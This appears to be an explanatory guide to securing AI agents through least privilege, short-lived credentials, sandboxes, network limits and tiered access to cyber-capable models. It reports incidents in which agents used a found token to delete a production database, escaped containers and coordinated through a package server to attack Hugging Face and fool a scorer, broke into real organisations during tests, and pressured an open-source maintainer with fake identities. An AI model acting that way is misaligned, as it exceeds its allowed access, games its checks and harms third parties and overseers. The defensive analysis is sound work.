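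Under default denial, the service refuses every tool call that no rule allows. The alternative is a list of forbidden actions, which Thakker considers a reasonable first step. Such a list is hard to complete. The example company might block the command that deletes a database, but an agent with a shell could write a short program that does the same thing under another name. If a rule is missing under default denial, a legitimate task usually fails and somebody reports it, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions can stay hidden until an agent or attacker uses it.

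Default denial limits an agent only as much as the allowed tools do, and allowing an unrestricted shell defeats most of its purpose. The agencies also warn that outdated allow lists can give agents more access than anyone intended.

The company should also enforce the agent's access limits in the database and the cloud account, not only in the harness. The harness can refuse forbidden tool calls from the agent, but someone who steals the agent's token can send requests without going through the harness.

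### One change, from crash to production

The example company can now set separate permissions for different steps of the crash repair. Thakker recommends letting the agent open an infrastructure change and run the trial, but applying the change only through the same review and pipeline as an engineer's change. The company's agent holds a credential for some steps, and its pipeline holds one for the others.

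| Step | Credential | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the crash | Agent: read one service's logs and settings for 15 minutes | Copy those logs and settings, with any customer data or passwords in them |
| Propose more memory | Agent: open a change in one repository | Submit a malicious change for review under the names of Dana and the agent |
| Run the trial | Pipeline: read the live settings | Map the company's network and copy any secrets in the settings |
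| Request deployment | Agent: request release of this one approved change | Release the approved change at a bad moment |
| Apply the change | Pipeline: alter this service's servers for 10 minutes | Take the service offline or alter it until the credential expires |

Here the agent never holds a credential that can change production, and the token that would do the most damage if stolen exists for ten minutes on a machine the agent doesn't control. If the agent borrowed Dana's login instead, a thief who stole it could do everything Dana can, from the first step onwards.

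The arrangement has weak points. Code in the proposed change may run during the trial, so the trial and the step that applies the change need different credentials. If the pipeline uses one powerful key for both, anyone who can propose a change may be able to run code with access to that key, which defeats the separation between proposing a change and applying it. The approval also has to cover the exact text the reviewer read. Otherwise, someone who stole the proposing token could add a line afterwards. And if Dana's login is still open on the laptop where the agent runs, the agent could propose a change under its own name and approve it under hers.

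### What NIST and the six agencies recommend

In October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Under them, each agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved as the stakes rise. Its permissions are kept separate from its decisions about what to try. A tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter records its actions.

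NIST intends organisations to use the tenets together and to apply them according to risk. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions, where the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. In the case of the planted bug report, delegation alone let the request through because Dana's name was on it, but a rule limiting the crash task to memory settings would have blocked the open port.

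The six agencies' provisions on privilege overlap with the tenets but include more mechanisms. For high-impact actions, the agencies ask for just-in-time credentials, which are issued only when the agent needs them. Agents should present fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. The agencies also want signed commands, and less trust in any agent that behaves oddly. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They should be able to delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

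A company can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens using two standards that NIST points to. OAuth 2.0 gives a program limited access on someone's behalf, and SPIFFE gives running programs their own identities. But according to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

How to identify an agent is still partly an open question. In February, NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, asked what information an agent's identity should include in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, as saying that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when such work begins. The centre received about 650 responses, and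 most of the people it heard from would rather adapt existing standards than replace them. It plans to demonstrate agent identity in a software development and operations setting, like the example company's, and to publish a practice guide with working designs.

Suppliers' products also limit which access rules the company can enforce. The company can write a rule that the diagnosis agent may only read the customer database, but the database would not enforce it because Prisma's credentials cannot be read-only. A proxy could hold the credential and block everything except reads, but the company would then have another system to build and protect.

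The agencies ask agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This check would expose an attacker who had replaced the harness. It would not detect prompt injection, which modifies no code, so an agent obeying instructions in a stranger's bug report would pass.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event in a post that Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes at length. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted its data.

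The agent was working on a routine task when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token that would let it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Nine seconds later, the agent had deleted the database and the volume's backups, which Railway kept inside the same volume.

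Crane wrote that Railway's process for creating the token gave him no warning of its reach, and that the interface required no confirmation before the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied publicly that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evaluations for it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover the data. He later confirmed that it had been recovered.

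The token's permissions and the location of the backups explain far more about the deletion than the agent's written "confession", and they don't depend on the model's account. Much of the attention went to that text, in which the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment and had broken its rules. The confession is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it reflects what happened during the task.

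Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion, and so would limiting the token to domains. With a separate backup, the deletion would have been only an inconvenience. Giving the agent its own identity would not have stopped it, because it used a different credential that it had found. Checking every request would also have failed, because the token did permit the deletion. Crane believed the token was narrow, and he may have thought he was following least privilege. A company can avoid his mistake by testing a new credential in a disposable environment, where somebody tries the actions it is supposed to forbid.

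### Is least privilege enough?

Least privilege has a large advantage over measures meant to make the model behave safely. An agent cannot delete a database if no credential within its reach permits deletion, however badly the model reasons and however clever the attacker is. The company doesn't need 300,000 tests to establish this, but it does need to know which credentials the agent can reach, and PocketOS was wrong about that.

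NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or use an abandoned credential to finish its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found working credentials and shared them with one another, according to Biometric Update. An agent's real permissions therefore include the access given by every unprotected key on the systems it can read. To limit the agent, the company also has to remove or secure credentials that other people left exposed, including former engineers.

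Access that an agent needs for its work is harder to limit. An agent whose job is to change network settings can also change them badly. The company can restrict it to one service for ten minutes, but if the task is to open a port for a new customer, a confused or hijacked agent can open it to the whole internet instead. No permission broad enough for the task excludes every harmful way of doing it. Finer rules help a little, for instance by refusing to open any port to all addresses, but somebody has to think of each rule.

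The company also has trouble predicting what the agent will need. Suppose a fixed, narrow set of permissions is enough for 95% of the infrastructure agent's 2,000 weekly tasks. The other 5% produce 100 requests a week for extra access, or about 14 a day. If people must review every request, they may start approving them without reading, a danger that NIST compares to the way attackers wear users down with repeated login prompts. If the company grants the extra access permanently to end the interruptions, the agent also has it during the other 1,900 tasks, and after a few months of such grants its permissions no longer follow the company's policy of least privilege.

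Least privilege is necessary, and it's probably the most dependable way for a company to limit the size of an accident. An agent can still take a bad action that its permissions allow, so the company also needs other controls, such as isolation, review and backups.

### Permissions that change with the task

The usual answer to unpredictable needs is to set the permissions for each task separately. The February concept paper asks whether authorisation should adapt in real time as an agent's circumstances change, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Much of the work so far concerns how to express and pass on narrower permissions. NIST describes several specifications:

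- Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a specific action. A traditional token might permit "write infrastructure", while one issued this way could permit only a change to the memory of one named service.
- Transaction Tokens carry the context of the original request from one system or agent to the next, so that authority can shrink each time someone delegates it.
- AuthZen gives programs a standard way to put a request to an outside policy decision point, so a company can use one set of rules for many tools.

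Model providers are also working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions in advance. This could reduce interruptions, but the approval is useful only if something outside the model enforces the plan.

None of these specifications determines which permissions a task should have. An engineer could choose them when assigning the work, but Dana asked the agent to find out why the service was crashing and does not yet know whether the repair involves memory, the network or the code. The agent could choose them after investigating, when it knows much more. But by then it has also read the bug reports, and an attacker who can use those to influence its request can influence its permissions. Adaptive permissions can therefore reintroduce the risk that least privilege was meant to remove.

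A workable compromise is to let the agent request permissions as it needs them and apply fixed rules to each request. The infrastructure agent starts every task with read access only. Once it has found the cause, it requests permission to propose a change to one named setting. The policy service checks the request against Dana's permissions, the agent's upper limit, and the kind of task she assigned. It automatically approves a memory change for a crashing service. A request to open a port goes to a network engineer because it falls outside the rules for crash repairs.

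If the rules can settle 90 of the 100 extra requests each week, people have only ten to consider and have time to read them. How well this works depends on how well the company has sorted its tasks. A category as vague as "fix the service" would allow almost any request, while a very narrow one would send most requests back to the engineers. The company can work out how broad to make its categories during the three-week read-only trial by recording which permissions each task would have used, before any of them can do harm.

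## Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. Those limits apply even to actions that an agent's permissions and credentials would allow.

Suppose the example company's infrastructure agent tries to delete the billing database. If the company relies on permissions, the database receives the request, checks the agent's credential and rejects it. If the agent runs in a sandbox with no network route to the database, the request never arrives. This difference matters most when an agent finds a credential that nobody meant it to have. The PocketOS agent, for example, could not have used the token it found if it had had no route to Railway's servers.

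A sandbox has to let an agent reach the systems it works on, and can't block the agent's bad changes there without also blocking good ones. A company therefore needs permissions and review for those systems, and a sandbox to keep the agent away from the rest.

### Containers and virtual machines

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and make network connections. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the code inside them uses the same kernel as the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs.

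Code in a container runs on the host's kernel, which lets it see only the container's own files, programs and connections. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor gives it a share of the host's processor and memory, and imitates devices such as disks and network cards. A full virtual machine has most of the devices of an ordinary computer. A lightweight one, or microVM, has only a few, so it starts faster and gives an attacker less code to probe.

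| Type | What it shares with the host | What an escape usually requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, processor and memory | A flaw in the host's kernel or the container software, or a careless setting | Starts almost instantly; uses little extra memory |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Processor and memory, through a hypervisor with few imitated devices | A flaw in the hypervisor | Starts slightly slower; needs memory for its own kernel |
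| Full virtual machine | Processor and memory, through a hypervisor with many imitated devices | A flaw in the hypervisor or one of those devices | Starts slowest; needs memory for a whole operating system |

Sharing the host's kernel with a sandbox is a serious weakness when a model that is good at finding flaws writes the code that runs inside. On 19 July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel by using either kind of virtual machine or Kata containers, which run each container inside a lightweight virtual machine.

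Some sandboxes fall between these types. Claude runs code for claude.ai chats in a container built with gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host's kernel. Files last only for the session. Anthropic notes that this setup keeps the possible damage small but also limits what Claude can do, since it has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's files.

The type of sandbox makes little difference if the company gives it access to sensitive resources. A full virtual machine that shares a folder containing an engineer's keys exposes those keys just as a container would.

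### NVIDIA's controls for coding agents

NVIDIA's AI red team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. Its main concern is indirect prompt injection, and it based the list on its experience attacking such systems.

The first control is to block network egress, meaning connections from the sandbox to the outside, except to known, trusted destinations. Otherwise, an injected instruction can make the agent send out files or give an attacker remote control of the machine. In Adversa's test of GitHub Copilot CLI, this control would have stopped the password file from reaching the attacker's server. NVIDIA also advises restricting DNS, the system that turns site names into network addresses, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the names an agent looks up.

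The sandbox should also block writes outside the workspace, the folder that holds the task's files. Some files elsewhere on a developer's machine run automatically, for example when the developer opens a command line. If an agent can edit one of them, an attacker's code may later run outside the sandbox.

The remaining mandatory control blocks writes to the agent's configuration files, even those inside the workspace. These files can contain commands that the harness runs outside the sandbox, and one malicious file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA would not let users approve these edits in the agent's interface, so they would have to change the files by hand. An agent that can edit its own limits can remove them, as Cursor's agent did when it switched off its sandbox in Forever Security's test.

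NVIDIA wants the operating system, rather than the harness, to enforce these limits. The harness can inspect a command before running it, but it can't control the other programs that the command starts. For example, the infrastructure agent might use an approved command to run a test script, which could then open a network connection. Operating system limits apply to the script as well.

NVIDIA's recommended controls deal with further failures:

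| Recommended control | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Block reads outside the workspace | The agent collects keys or maps the rest of the machine |
| Put the whole code editor and everything it starts in the sandbox | Add-ons and start-up scripts run without limits |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | A kernel flaw gives the agent control of the host |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation | An old approval covers a new and harmful action |
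| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | An injected instruction makes the agent reveal a key |
| Clear or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Code and secrets from earlier tasks pile up |

NVIDIA sorts an agent's actions into tiers to keep approval requests rare enough for people to read. The company bans access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override the ban. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. A short list of exceptions allows the access that particular tools need. A person decides everything else case by case.

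### The federal practice for agents under test

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the trade publication CyberScoop called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI model tests.

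NVIDIA's list mainly covers outsiders hijacking an agent, but the agencies also plan for an agent that looks for a way out of its sandbox on its own. They tell operators to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations, and to restrict communication between agents to intended channels.

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The operator builds a new environment for each run and destroys it afterwards, so that one agent can't leave tools, credentials or messages for the next. They also recommend a strict allowlist of network destinations. Any traffic the agent needs should pass through a single monitored gateway, where the operator can record and block it.

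At the example company, each of the 2,000 weekly tasks would start on a new virtual machine that can connect only to the gateway. The gateway would pass traffic to the code repository, a package server and the model provider. Allowing a whole website often gives too much access. If the gateway allows all of GitHub, a hijacked agent can post a stolen key in a stranger's project. The gateway should allow only the company's own repositories and the kinds of request the task needs.

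The agencies also want operators to red-team these controls before relying on them, and to use AI systems for the red-teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

### Why a test environment needs the same protection

Companies often protect test systems less carefully than production because the data in them is fake. Fake data limits what an attacker can steal, but not what an agent inside the test environment can do to other systems. Anthropic concludes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

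A model can be more dangerous in a test than in ordinary use. To measure what it can do, testers switch off the filters that protect ordinary customers, tell the model to attack something and leave it working for hours. They may be using a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during a cyber test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and harness of the ChatGPT product.

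The example company's red team has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its copy of the pipeline might use the same package server as the live pipeline, so an agent that took control of that server from inside the copy could tamper with software on its way to production.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had designed its test environment to give each run its own isolated container. Many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally so that they would not have to contact public sites. OpenAI says it had tested and validated this sandbox.

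The server offered a way round the isolation because it had internet access for fetching packages. Many of the agents also shared a credential for the server and could both read from it and write to it. In May 2026 they began leaving one another notes there, and by the end of the month some had used the server to reach the internet. On 4 July their activity caused it to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and blocked the weak points it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

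OpenAI's other limits had partly worked. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. The outbound controls stopped this attempt, but the agent then got out through the package server. Blocking known flaws in the server was a weak fix, because the server still had a connection that the agents were not supposed to have.

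Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used the message board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and downloading four private code repositories.

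Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Testers can give agents less reason to break out of a sandbox by checking that each task has a solution and giving the agent an acceptable way to stop.

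OpenAI first cut off all outbound access and removed the package server from the environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. If each layer had a 1% chance of being open by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of both being open would be 0.01%. That advantage disappears if both layers allow traffic to the same service, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

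The changes seem well suited to the failure, but the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### One contractor and four developers

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The runs took place in an environment operated by Irregular, the testing firm that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was live and Claude didn't have to break out of the test environment.

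In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so testers could read thousands of records without seeing a problem. It would have been much easier to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run, and to cancel the run if the attempt succeeded. Anthropic agrees that checking every internet route beforehand would have helped. The federal practices include similar checks before agents restart after an incident. However, a connection test would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because their direct route to the internet was closed.

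The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. It revised that view in a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic now says Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. When researchers edited Mythos 5's record to make the targets look more real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

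Operators therefore shouldn't count on an agent to notice where the test ends. It is still worth stating the scope clearly, as the federal agencies recommend, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes ignored an explicit scope in AISI's test. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic has since hardened its environments and set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed.

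Irregular's error also affected other customers. For one scenario, its engineers had invented a company name that matched a real but little-known website, which their background check had missed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular blamed Meta's incident on the environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's Gemini was later implicated too. Rankiteo, which aggregates breach reports and is a weaker source than the others, describes a configuration error that let Gemini into the systems of three companies during an Irregular exercise.

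Accounts differ on why the connection was open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the access was meant to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Either way, the developers and the contractor had no shared record of which connections each test had.

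Irregular disabled the scenario and reviewed its logs. It plans to agree on each test's set-up with customers in writing and to keep checking whether invented names match real sites. When the example company hires outside testers, it should ask for a list of every connection and test the sandbox itself, because one contractor's mistake can connect all of that contractor's customers' agents to the internet.

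### AISI's runs with live internet access

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a cyber security challenge, over 122 runs, with the developers' filters off. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough.

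Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's August 2026 incident report. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nine of the 10 runs were by Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs altogether, a rate of about 21%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. The runs used similar versions of one difficult task, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

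The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI. But an agent with an open internet connection can harm others without escaping. Protecting outsiders requires limits on network traffic, and here the last barrier was a volunteer who read the code carefully.

AISI is building fine-grained network controls for these exercises and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

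### What isolation costs

Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Cutting off access can make the test safer, but a model that can't look up a technique or download a tool may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. Its developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

This is a good argument for connecting a few tests of whole attacks to the internet, but a weaker one for open access, since AISI already used fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. If agents need the internet mainly to download tools, staff can install the tools beforehand. If agents need websites, testers can supply saved copies or build imitations, though imitations take time to build and a model may notice them. OpenAI now limits its high-risk workloads to a service that provides cached internet content,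 and only for tasks that require it.

OpenAI describes the cost and delay to its research as significant. The cost should be much lower for an adopting organisation because its agents mostly use the same few services. The example company could fill its package server in advance, make it read-only for agents and remove the server's route to the internet. If 3% of the 2,000 weekly tasks needed a package that wasn't there, staff would get 60 requests a week. At five minutes each, the requests would take five hours to handle, and some agents would have to wait until morning.

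The diagnosis agent would lose more, because part of its job is to search the web for error messages. The gateway could pass only a standard error code, and only to the official documentation sites of the software the company uses. The agent would miss some answers on public forums, where engineers often post fixes before they appear in the documentation. When the documentation has no answer, an engineer could search those forums by hand, so that the agent, which reads customer records, would not need open access to the internet.

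## Which staff and systems may use the most dangerous capabilities

Capability access limits which people and systems may use a given model or feature. It is separate from agent permissions, which limit what an agent may reach. Suppose Maya, a security engineer at the example company, asks a model to find a flaw in the billing service and write a working exploit. The model can do this inside its sandbox without a production credential, so agent permissions and network limits do not block the request. But Maya can copy the exploit to another machine and use it. To prevent that, the company has to limit who may ask for exploits.

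Capability access can't replace permissions either, since the clean-up agent needs only an ordinary model to delete customer data.

### Ways to limit access

An approved-model list names the models that staff and agents may use. At the example company, the gateway that carries traffic to the model provider could refuse requests for any other model. A single list applies to everyone, so adding an exploit-finding model for Maya would also make it available to the documentation agent. Entitlement by role avoids this by giving access to each model only to a named group, such as the security team.

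Developers add their own limits. In a vetted-user programme, the developer checks a customer's identity and work before relaxing the filters. The developer may also offer restricted variants of the same model, with strict filters for the public and looser ones for approved customers.

Emergency access, often called break-glass access, gives someone a capability for a few hours during an incident and then removes it automatically.

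All these limits depend on protecting the model's weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without filters or logs, and has no account for the developer to suspend. When employees use an unfiltered version inside the company, the developer can still record what they do.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model, with identical weights. Fable is for general use, while only vetted people and organisations may use Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for their November successors.

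Fable checks for dangerous cyber requests in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags traffic that looks related to cyber security. A second model then assesses the conversation, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so Fable 5.1 is only about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8.

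The filters hold back a lot of ability. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. (Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in a later version, and the test left out the browser's own sandbox.)

Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. This favours defenders, who usually have the source code of their own software, while outside attackers usually do not. The distinction is rough, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software.

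Anthropic has widened access to Mythos quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave an early version to 11 partners in April, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a three-tier programme, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

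| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

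Defense Access also requires applicants to use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it bans long-lived keys. Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

After a company is approved, an administrator must assign the model to a role or a workspace, which is a separate area with its own members, before staff can use it. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, if a company exceeds its user limit, every assigned workspace loses access until the number of users falls. On the Team plan, every user gets access, so the example company would need a different plan to restrict the model to its security team.

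The Red Team tier removes most of the filters' effect. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate at this tier was 68%, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a rate of 67.6% without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security, but otherwise it relies mainly on vetting and monitoring at this tier. Customers must therefore let Anthropic retain their data unless they have an exemption, so Anthropic may hold records of their unpatched flaws.

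A company can benefit from the stronger model without giving anyone direct access to it. Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches, runs on Mythos and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. OpenAI now uses the scheme to control access within Daybreak, its wider cyber security programme.

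OpenAI's Daybreak security project has had two levels since August. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Daybreak Blue as the recommended starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red members may also do offensive work and can use a model that OpenAI trained specifically for security, according to The Stack.

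OpenAI's terms limit trusted access to an approved organisation, its API keys and specific users. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and may not share the credentials with third parties. It must report any suspected misuse immediately, and must cover third parties' claims if someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access at any time without a refund.

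The example company could also hire an approved partner. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, NCC Group and others that use the models on their customers' behalf. The partner holds the access, so the customer gets the findings without having to protect another set of accounts with dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI was stricter with Astra, and in September it limited the model's advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. It also set Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past Astra's refusals, leaving OpenAI's separate filters and account monitoring to catch it.

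### Access inside the developers

Employees can use a new model months before customers do, so a developer also needs limits on its own staff. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It had also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that people or systems hold even when they do not need it.

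The halt is good evidence that OpenAI will restrict internal use even when this delays its research. But in its August posts, OpenAI sets requirements for workloads without stating who may run them, how many employees can use Astra without cyber filters, which jobs qualify for that access, or how many people must agree before someone copies the weights.

Anthropic publishes the user limit for each customer tier, but neither company appears to have published an equivalent limit for its own staff. According to Anthropic's system card, the company monitors internal use of Mythos 5.1, and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards exists during training. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether an employee must meet a stricter test than a customer's penetration tester.

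Without naming anyone, a developer could disclose how many people have standing access to the weights, whether copying them requires two people, and how quickly it revokes access when employees leave. Keeping the names secret is sensible because attackers could use them to choose targets, but this is a weak reason to withhold totals. Outside evaluators could check the figures. OpenAI has already given CAISI and AISI access to a cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, though for testing the model and its safeguards rather than auditing staff access.

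### A scheme for the example company

Suppose the company has 300 engineers, six of them in the security team. Most need no special access, because ordinary models can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. The company should apply for Defense Access only if filters block work it needs, such as checking whether a reported flaw is exploitable.

| User | Capability | Where they may use it | When access ends |
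|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and ordinary agents | General models with filters | Their normal work | When their role changes |
| Maya and three security colleagues | Defense Access | Listed company code, on isolated machines | After 90 days unless renewed |
| On-call responder | Defense Access | Evidence from one incident, on the same machines | After four hours |
| Outside testing firm | The firm's own Red Team Access | A copy of the pipeline | When the exercise ends |

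The head of security approves the four entitlements but holds none of them, so nobody can grant access to themselves. The company leaves exploit development to an outside firm because it has no full-time red team and Anthropic reserves Red Team Access for teams whose core work is offensive security. The outside firm must apply in its own name and get separate approval for work on customers' systems.

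Maya may use the model on repositories the company owns and has listed. If she finds a flaw in a third-party library, she tests it in a private copy and reports it to the library's maintainers. She may not run an exploit against production or anyone else's server, even to prove a flaw is real.

The isolated machines hold no production credentials and connect only to the model provider and a read-only copy of the code. Their output goes into a restricted folder, because hundreds of people could see a working exploit in a ticket before anyone had fixed the flaw. This rule is easy to forget, since engineers normally attach evidence to tickets.

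For each session, the company logs the user, the project, the prompts, the model's output and the commands that ran. It should keep the log on a system the four users cannot alter. If each of them runs five sessions a week, a colleague who spends ten minutes on each session can review all 20 in under three and a half hours. If all 300 engineers had access, the same review would take 250 hours a week.

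When someone leaves, the company should disable their login, end their open sessions and revoke their keys on the same day. If the company instead waits for a seven-day key to expire, the former employee could keep using it for almost a week. The company should also recover any exploits the person stored, because closing an account does not remove files from a laptop.

In an emergency, two managers approve four hours of access, and somebody reviews its use on the next working day. The company needs the vendor's approval before any emergency, because even the two-day target for Defense Access is too slow if an intruder is already in the network.

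Ordinary agents keep using filtered models because they read text from strangers. The company could allow one automated scanner to use the stronger model if it reads only the company's own code and sends its findings to the restricted folder.

### The argument for restriction

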